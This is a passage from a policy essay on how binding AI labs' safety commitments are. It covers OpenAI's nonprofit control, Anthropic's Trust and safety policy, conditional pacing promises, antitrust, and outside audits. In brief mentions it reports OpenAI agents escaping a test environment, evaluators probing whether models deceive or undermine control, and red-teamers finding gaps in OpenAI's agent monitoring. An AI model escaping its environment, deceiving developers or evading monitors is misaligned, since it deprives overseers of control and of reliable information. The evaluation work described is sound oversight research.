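- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is below OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the for-profit's board.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the for-profit's mission or a reduction in its own right to appoint directors.

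This arrangement is more enforceable than anything OpenAI had before. California can take disputes to a San Francisco court, and only OpenAI and the Attorney General together can end the agreement. Nonprofit control also survived a serious attempt to remove it, probably because OpenAI needed two officials not to object and they could have delayed the deal in court. Musk sued as a donor and lost because he had waited too long.

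The legal text is weaker than Delaware's summary. Delaware announced that the nonprofit "will retain control", but under the California memorandum it keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. California would get notice but no automatic veto. The memorandum also sets no fixed penalty for a breach, so a court would have to decide the penalty.

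The nonprofit's independence is another problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year by campaigners, found that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors did not also sit on the for-profit's board. The second, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for that appointment. OpenAI met this condition, and a safety researcher is a more meaningful choice than many others would have been. But the other nine directors sit on both boards, so they still have to oversee themselves.

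The campaigners also write that the memorandum obliges the nonprofit to staff and resource its safety committee properly. The memorandum contains no such rule, but it entitles the nonprofit to use the for-profit's staff and technology for free where it reasonably needs them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the critic Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee's power to halt a model would be a good test of that control. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment, according to Fortune. Weissman's criticism would be much weaker if the committee ordered either pause, but the committee's power remains untested if managers made both decisions alone.

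### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The directors have wide discretion over that balance, and only shareholders with large enough stakes can sue over it. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, because its directors may not consider profit at all when deciding safety questions.

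Anthropic's more distinctive device is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, a share designed to grow to a majority. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible protection against incompetent trustees, but it also allows the people the Trust is supposed to restrain to remove the restraint.

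Under the current version of its safety policy, Anthropic's board approves any change "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees cannot veto one. If the trustees objected to dropping the pause commitment in February 2026, their strongest response would have been to replace directors.

The board and the Trust do have a veto in one important case. Both must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. A veto is useful here because a company in a close race will find that argument very tempting. But the policy does not name anyone to decide when the argument has played a "major role", so the executives who write and approve the report will probably make that judgement first.

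No public conflict has yet tested the Trust. Anthropic's planned stock market listing may, since it will bring in shareholders who invested for the returns. Karpf objects that Amodei is worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay the listing.

### Who can change each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who can change it | Tested under commercial pressure? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
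| OpenAI board's power to fire the chief executive | Nonprofit's board | Yes, in 2023 | Altman returned within five days |
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI and its investors | Yes, in 2025 | They removed it |
| Microsoft's loss of rights at AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft | Yes | It apparently ended in April 2026 |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Yes | The board dropped the pause commitment |
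| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Nonprofit's board, after notice to California | Yes, in 2024–25 | It survived, with conditions |
| California's conditions | OpenAI and the Attorney General together | Only in part | OpenAI met the deadline for a new director |
| Merge-and-assist clause | OpenAI | No | Microsoft reportedly gained a veto over mergers |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Its board and shareholders | No | No change |
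| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A supermajority of shareholders, even without the trustees' consent | No | It gained powers over outside review in 2026 |

Of the five arrangements that faced a clear test, only nonprofit control survived, and it was the only one that public officials defended. In the other four, the people who stood to gain from a change could make it themselves or put enough pressure on those who could to get it. Five cases from two companies are a small sample, but the theory of time inconsistency predicts the same result.

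### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab may want to be careful but fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. A promise to hold back if others do addresses that fear, because the lab never has to hold back alone. It is also easier to believe than an unconditional promise, since the lab has less reason to break it.

One of Anthropic's remaining conditional pauses is of this kind, since it applies only if all of Anthropic's serious competitors have strong safeguards. The policy also contains a weaker promise. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

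Conditional promises can fail without anyone breaking them. If two labs each promise to be careful once the other is, both can keep racing without breaking their word. For both to become careful, one has to go first or they have to start together.

The requirement that "all" competitors have strong safeguards is also hard to meet. Suppose a lab has five competitors, each with an independent 90% chance of having them. The chance that all five do is only 59%. One careless company can release everyone else from their promises, and this becomes more likely as the number of companies grows.

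Each lab also needs to know things that its rivals normally keep secret, such as what unreleased models they have, when they plan to train the next one and how well their safeguards work. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply, and a lab that wants to go ahead can resolve that doubt in its own favour.

In his September essay, Amodei called embedding outside evaluators in labs, with access similar to an employee's, the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. He is right that evaluators cannot punish anyone. But a conditional promise depends less on government penalties than a bank rule does, because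 rivals can respond to a reported breach by ending their own restraint. That threat may deter cheating, although carrying it out would restart the race.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), it called for common measurements and incident reporting, which would help labs check one another's claims. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. This resembles the pause commitment Anthropic dropped nine months earlier, but OpenAI is proposing it for all frontier labs.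 The proposal's value will depend on who decides that a lab has crossed a threshold.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. The firmer and more mutual a promise to slow down is, the more it looks like one.

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, and that they did so largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress gives paying customers less for their money. They object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to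 a company slowing down on its own. None of the four companies immediately responded to a request for comment.

The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, because competitors may lawfully reach the same decision separately. A few public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement. If the subscribers do prove one, the companies' good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding would lead engineers to design unsafe structures. Shared safety tests would probably be easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast models improve, since companies in many industries lawfully set standards together.

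Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI could begin without waiting for one. They may have had different things in mind. Amodei wanted limits on the pace of progress, which carry more legal risk, while Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety.

Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that meet to discuss release dates could easily discuss prices too. But the alternative is for each company to slow down alone, which labs say they cannot do. A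 waiver that covered only listed topics, with an official in the room and a written record, would address much of the worry about collusion. The record would also provide a dated account of the labs' reasoning.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The brokers' body is private, but it can fine and expel its members, and a broker generally cannot deal with the public without belonging to it. Unless the law similarly required labs to belong to an AI body, a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

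### Stronger commitments and their costs

Labs could make firmer promises than any they have made so far, for example by signing contracts that outsiders can enforce. A lab could promise a state, a university or its own employees that it will not deploy a model without certain safeguards, and give the other party the right to sue. California's memorandum with OpenAI shows that this is possible.

The main difficulty is choosing which outsider can enforce the promise. A friendly one may agree to waive it, as Microsoft and OpenAI apparently did with their AGI clause. A rival may sue for its own advantage, as OpenAI says Musk did. An attorney general is better placed than either, but may want higher office or be succeeded by someone with other priorities. Courts are also slow, and a model can go out of date before a judge decides what a term like "adequate" means.

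A lab could also deposit money with an independent trustee and forfeit it if an arbitrator decided that the lab had broken its promise. In the payoff model, the deposit deters a breach only if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. If a lab would gain $10 billion by releasing a model early and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit must be at least $20 billion.

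Few labs could leave that much money idle, and a smaller deposit might be worse than none. When a group of Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could likewise treat a $1 billion deposit as the price of breaking its commitment. A large deposit also gives the lab more reason to hide a breach, so it would be dangerous without a good way to detect breaches.

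Notice periods are much less of a burden on a lab. A lab would announce a plan to weaken a commitment and then wait, perhaps for 90 days, before the change took effect. Staff, customers and officials could object while there was still time to influence the decision. Anthropic currently promises to publish a new version of its safety policy "prior to or on its effective date", so it could change the policy without notice. OpenAI's 21 days' notice for changes to its governance is better, but short for a state that may need to hire experts before it can respond.

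A notice period can delay the correction of a mistake. If a lab learned that one of its own rules was making a model more dangerous, it should not have to follow the rule for another three months. The lab could exempt changes that clearly strengthen safeguards, but many revisions strengthen some safeguards and weaken others, and the lab would decide how to describe them. Notice also achieves little if nobody uses the time. Still, giving notice is a very small burden for a sincere lab, so a lab that refuses to give any should have to explain why.

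The most serious objection to any binding promise is that the lab may bind itself to the wrong thing. Suppose OpenAI's founders had signed an enforceable contract in 2015 to publish all their research and code. They would have looked trustworthy at the time, but a decade later a court could have ordered OpenAI to publish models capable of helping people make weapons or break into computers. Sutskever's warning about unscrupulous developers would have been no defence.

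The objection is weaker against binding procedures, such as giving notice, disclosing every weakened commitment or letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. These can go wrong too, but a lab can follow them and still change its mind about what is safe.

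## Audits: can outsiders check reasons as well as results

Rules about notice and disclosure help only if someone outside the lab can check that it follows them. An auditor could check any of these:

- A model audit asks whether a model meets a standard, such as refusing to help people make weapons.
- A procedure audit asks whether a lab did what its own policy says, such as running its tests on time.
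- A reasons audit asks whether the reasons a lab gave the public match the reasons its decision-makers gave one another.

A lab can pass a procedure audit and fail a reasons audit, as OpenAI might have done over openness in early 2016.

A model audit mainly requires the model, preferably including a version without its safeguards. A procedure audit requires test logs, dates and sign-offs. A reasons audit requires more sensitive material: the memos that recommended a decision, the papers that went to the board, unredacted versions of published reports, and interviews with people who argued on each side. The auditor would need documents from when the promise was made and from when the lab changed it.

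Few audits try to check a lab's reasons as well as its results. Labs rarely share the internal documents that record their reasoning, and any legal advice in them may be privileged. Most AI evaluators specialize in testing models, which doesn't prepare them well to read board papers. There is also no agreed standard for how closely different accounts of a lab's reasons must match. Anthropic and Karnofsky stressed different reasons for dropping the pause commitment, and an auditor would have to decide whether that was a discrepancy or an ordinary difference of emphasis.

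Financial auditors already check intentions in one narrow area. Accounting rules let a company ignore changes in the market price of some bonds if it intends to hold them until they mature. The auditor compares that stated intention with board minutes, investment plans and past sales, and a company that sells early can lose this treatment. The check is feasible because the intention is specific and later conduct can contradict it. An AI lab's commitment such as "We will give this team a fifth of our compute" is specific enough for a similar check, but "we want AI to benefit everyone" is too vague.

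### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right executives approved a Risk Report but not consider whether they should have approved it.

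Outside review of the Risk Reports themselves goes further, but the policy requires it only when both Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

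The terms are strong once a review begins. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have relatives, partners or housemates there. The Trust must approve the reviewer. Reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can criticise the redactions and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

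Under the policy, Anthropic promises reviewers only the report, though it expects to spend some time answering their questions. Staff also write internal feedback on each report, which goes to the board and the Trust. An auditor checking Anthropic's reasons would be more interested in that feedback than in the report, because disagreement among staff is most likely to appear there.

METR has sometimes seen more than this minimum. For its review of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR (2026) says it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It found that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match (METR, 2026).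 Anthropic's policy did not require it to accept any of this.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it is letting evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

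In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings; and Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will investigate whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

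| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access to assess risk | A task agreed with each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their results, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information; METR can disclose that it did, and whether this mattered | OpenAI can remove confidential information; Apollo Research can explain the limits on its work |
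| Payment | No fee for METR's first major assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | METR relies on donations |
| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic could withdraw access | The pilots expire, and OpenAI can decline to renew them |

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the "employee level" access he promised with a much more restrictive pilot. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's. However, OpenAI calls this a first phase, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and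 talking to employees. If later phases are no broader, OpenAI will have replaced a strong promise with a weaker one without announcing the change.

The right to describe limits has already proved useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that less than three weeks into the pilot, Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent a definite answer. Without that right, readers of an inconclusive final report might have assumed that the evaluators had looked everywhere and found nothing.

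### A public claim and its private version

METR's work at Anthropic has produced the closest thing so far to a published audit of a lab's reasons. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

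METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the speedup in AI progress at "less than two". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement was true as a best guess, but it left out the company's doubt. That doubt mattered because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of the threshold that can make outside review compulsory.

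Even this only compared two formal documents. Anthropic shares the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, so its writers knew it would have many readers. METR did not report what executives had said to one another about how to word the public sentence, which an audit of reasons would have to find out.

METR also studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that by October the models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

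Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust because, as the evaluators disclose, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give it the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's UK office, wrote to the committee that this was "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

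Earlier redactions had mattered less. In October 2025, METR (2025) judged that the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that redacted information was important to its conclusions only where explicitly noted. Labs seem to find it hardest to be open when an audit concerns the speed of their own research, which is also what rivals most want to know.

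An outside test bears on another public claim. California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under constant oversight. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes how one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for ways around the company's monitoring. They found several. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a major stage of training. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The testers were not investigating OpenAI's public statements, so California would still have to show that those statements covered training runs and that whoever wrote them knew the runs were not monitored.

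### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants in which the researchers and the state regulator tested a different system.

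For a randomly chosen group of about half the plants, the experiment changed several things together:

1. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers returned to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements. These visits are known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

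Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful only under the new one, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters.

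Plants in the new system also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator. Better auditing probably worked because the regulator could punish a plant once its true emissions were known. The experiment changed several parts of the audit system at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

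Some of this would be hard to copy in AI. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of groups can assess the most capable models. If there were five and two had conflicts of interest at a particular lab, the lab could easily guess which auditor it would get. An auditor in Gujarat could also risk annoying one plant because there were hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator that falls out with one of four leading labs loses access to a quarter of the labs it studies.

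Central payment would be easy to arrange, for instance through a levy on labs, but it might not achieve much. METR already relies on donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Anthropic can't cut METR's pay, but it can withdraw the access that METR needs as much as a Gujarati auditor needed fees. The closest equivalent to the central fund would be a rule that someone other than the lab decides which evaluators get access and how long they keep it.

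Back-checks suit some AI audits better than others. A second team can rerun a test on the same model or recount the same computing logs. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has made the related point that repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second auditor could also reread the memos behind a decision, but could not repeat the meeting where executives made it.

### Proposals and objections

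*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for claims about AI safety and security. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously and assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. A common scale would let readers tell a brief review from a thorough investigation, since a company might otherwise call either one an "independent audit" in a press release.

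Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies eventually decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. This would give those bodies much more power than any current evaluator has. METR has described how independent researchers could investigate after an AI system misbehaves, including what access they might need.

Labs' main objection to outside audits is confidentiality. An auditor who works at several labs could carry secrets between them, and hackers could steal secrets from the auditor. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May they probed its systems and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff discuss unreleased models only by codename (METR,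 2026). These precautions address some of the worry about theft, but they don't stop a lab from using confidentiality to keep an auditor's evidence from the public.

Another argument concerns capture, meaning that auditors come to serve those they audit. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

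In its recent reports, METR criticised the February report and disclosed how much of its evidence Anthropic had removed, which suggests that METR doesn't write whatever Anthropic wants. But Anthropic tolerated those findings. Nobody knows what would happen if METR reported something that threatened a major release, and Gyges is right that METR's access would then depend on the company it had just criticised.

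Auditors are in short supply. METR could spare only a small team to study one question at one lab. It once had to explain, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that its early work with GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit and was done under non-disclosure agreements. GovAI suggests that a lab could encourage new organisations by promising to work with them. Labs could also give some of the work to other professions, such as accountants, who can't judge whether a model is dangerous but are used to checking budgets and approvals.

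When people expect an auditor to read their reasons, they may stop writing them down. Altman already preferred in 2018 to keep some subjects out of email. If executives move difficult conversations to the phone, an auditor could find a file that matches the public statement, and the lab's staff would lose a record of why they made a decision.

Central banking offers some evidence. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a delay of several years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found signs that members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and suggests that the better preparation mattered more. An auditor who reads a lab's papers privately should have a weaker effect than a published transcript. However, a lab's executives can settle a question informally, while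 central bankers have to hold their formal meetings.

A lab could limit the damage by requiring a short memo for a few important decisions, such as weakening a commitment or releasing a model despite objections. Each memo would record the reasons and any dissent, and an auditor would read it after a fixed delay. Executives could still write a misleading memo, but colleagues who knew the real reasons could object at the time.

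### Auditing a promise of compute

A promise to give one team a fixed share of a lab's computing power is unusually easy to audit, because computers keep logs. An audit would help with OpenAI's 20% promise to its superalignment team, because outsiders still cannot tell how much the team received. The lab and numbers in the following example are invented.

On 1 July, the lab promises to give a safety team, in each of the next four years, 20% of the compute it has "secured to date". An auditor arrives a year later.

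**Define the denominator.** On the day of the promise, the lab had 10,000 chips running and had ordered 5,000 newer ones, each as fast as two of the old. "Secured" could mean only the chips in use or could include the order. Measured in hours on an old chip, and with 8,760 hours in a year, the annual totals are:

- in use only: 10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million hours, so the team is due 17.5 million
- including the order: 20,000 × 8,760 = 175.2 million hours, so the team is due 35 million

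The auditor asks the lab to choose a definition before anyone opens the logs. She reads the emails and budget papers from the weeks around 1 July to see which definition the lab was using then. Converting everything to old-chip hours also matters, because the lab could otherwise meet its target with its slowest machines.

To check that the logs are complete, the auditor compares the total hours in them with cloud invoices and electricity bills. A large difference could mean that some machines are missing from the logs.

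In the logs, 9 million hours are listed under the safety team. Some of that could be product work labeled as safety, so the auditor picks 200 of the hours at random and looks up the job that was running in each. In 30 of them, or 15%, the job was product work. With a sampling error of about 5 percentage points either way, between 7.2 and 8.1 million hours were real safety work.

Even the higher figure is only 9% of the smaller denominator and under 5% of the larger one. The lab missed its target on either definition, so in this case the auditor doesn't have to settle what "secured" meant.

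The safety team might have used little compute because it asked for little, so the auditor checks how much it requested and why managers refused. Suppose it requested 30 million hours of compute and managers refused 21 million. The auditor reads the reasons managers gave for a sample of the refusals and compares them with decisions on requests of similar size from product teams. The lab has a partial excuse if managers turned down the safety team because its experiments were badly designed, but not if they wrote that a product launch came first. The auditor also interviews the team, because researchers who expect a refusal may stop asking and leave no trace in the records.

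The auditor now knows that the lab missed its target, but not whether anyone meant to meet it. She looks for a budget from before 1 July that set aside the compute. If there was one and managers later cut it, the lab probably made the promise sincerely and moved away from it later. If there never was one, she asks the executives who approved the announcement how they expected to deliver the compute. She also looks for the earliest record of any of them writing that the target was unrealistic, and checks what the lab told the public after that.

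The lab could publish most of the result without helping its rivals. The auditor could report the team's share under each definition, the proportion of requests that managers refused, and whether internal budgets had ever included the promised amount. None of this would reveal how many chips the lab owns.
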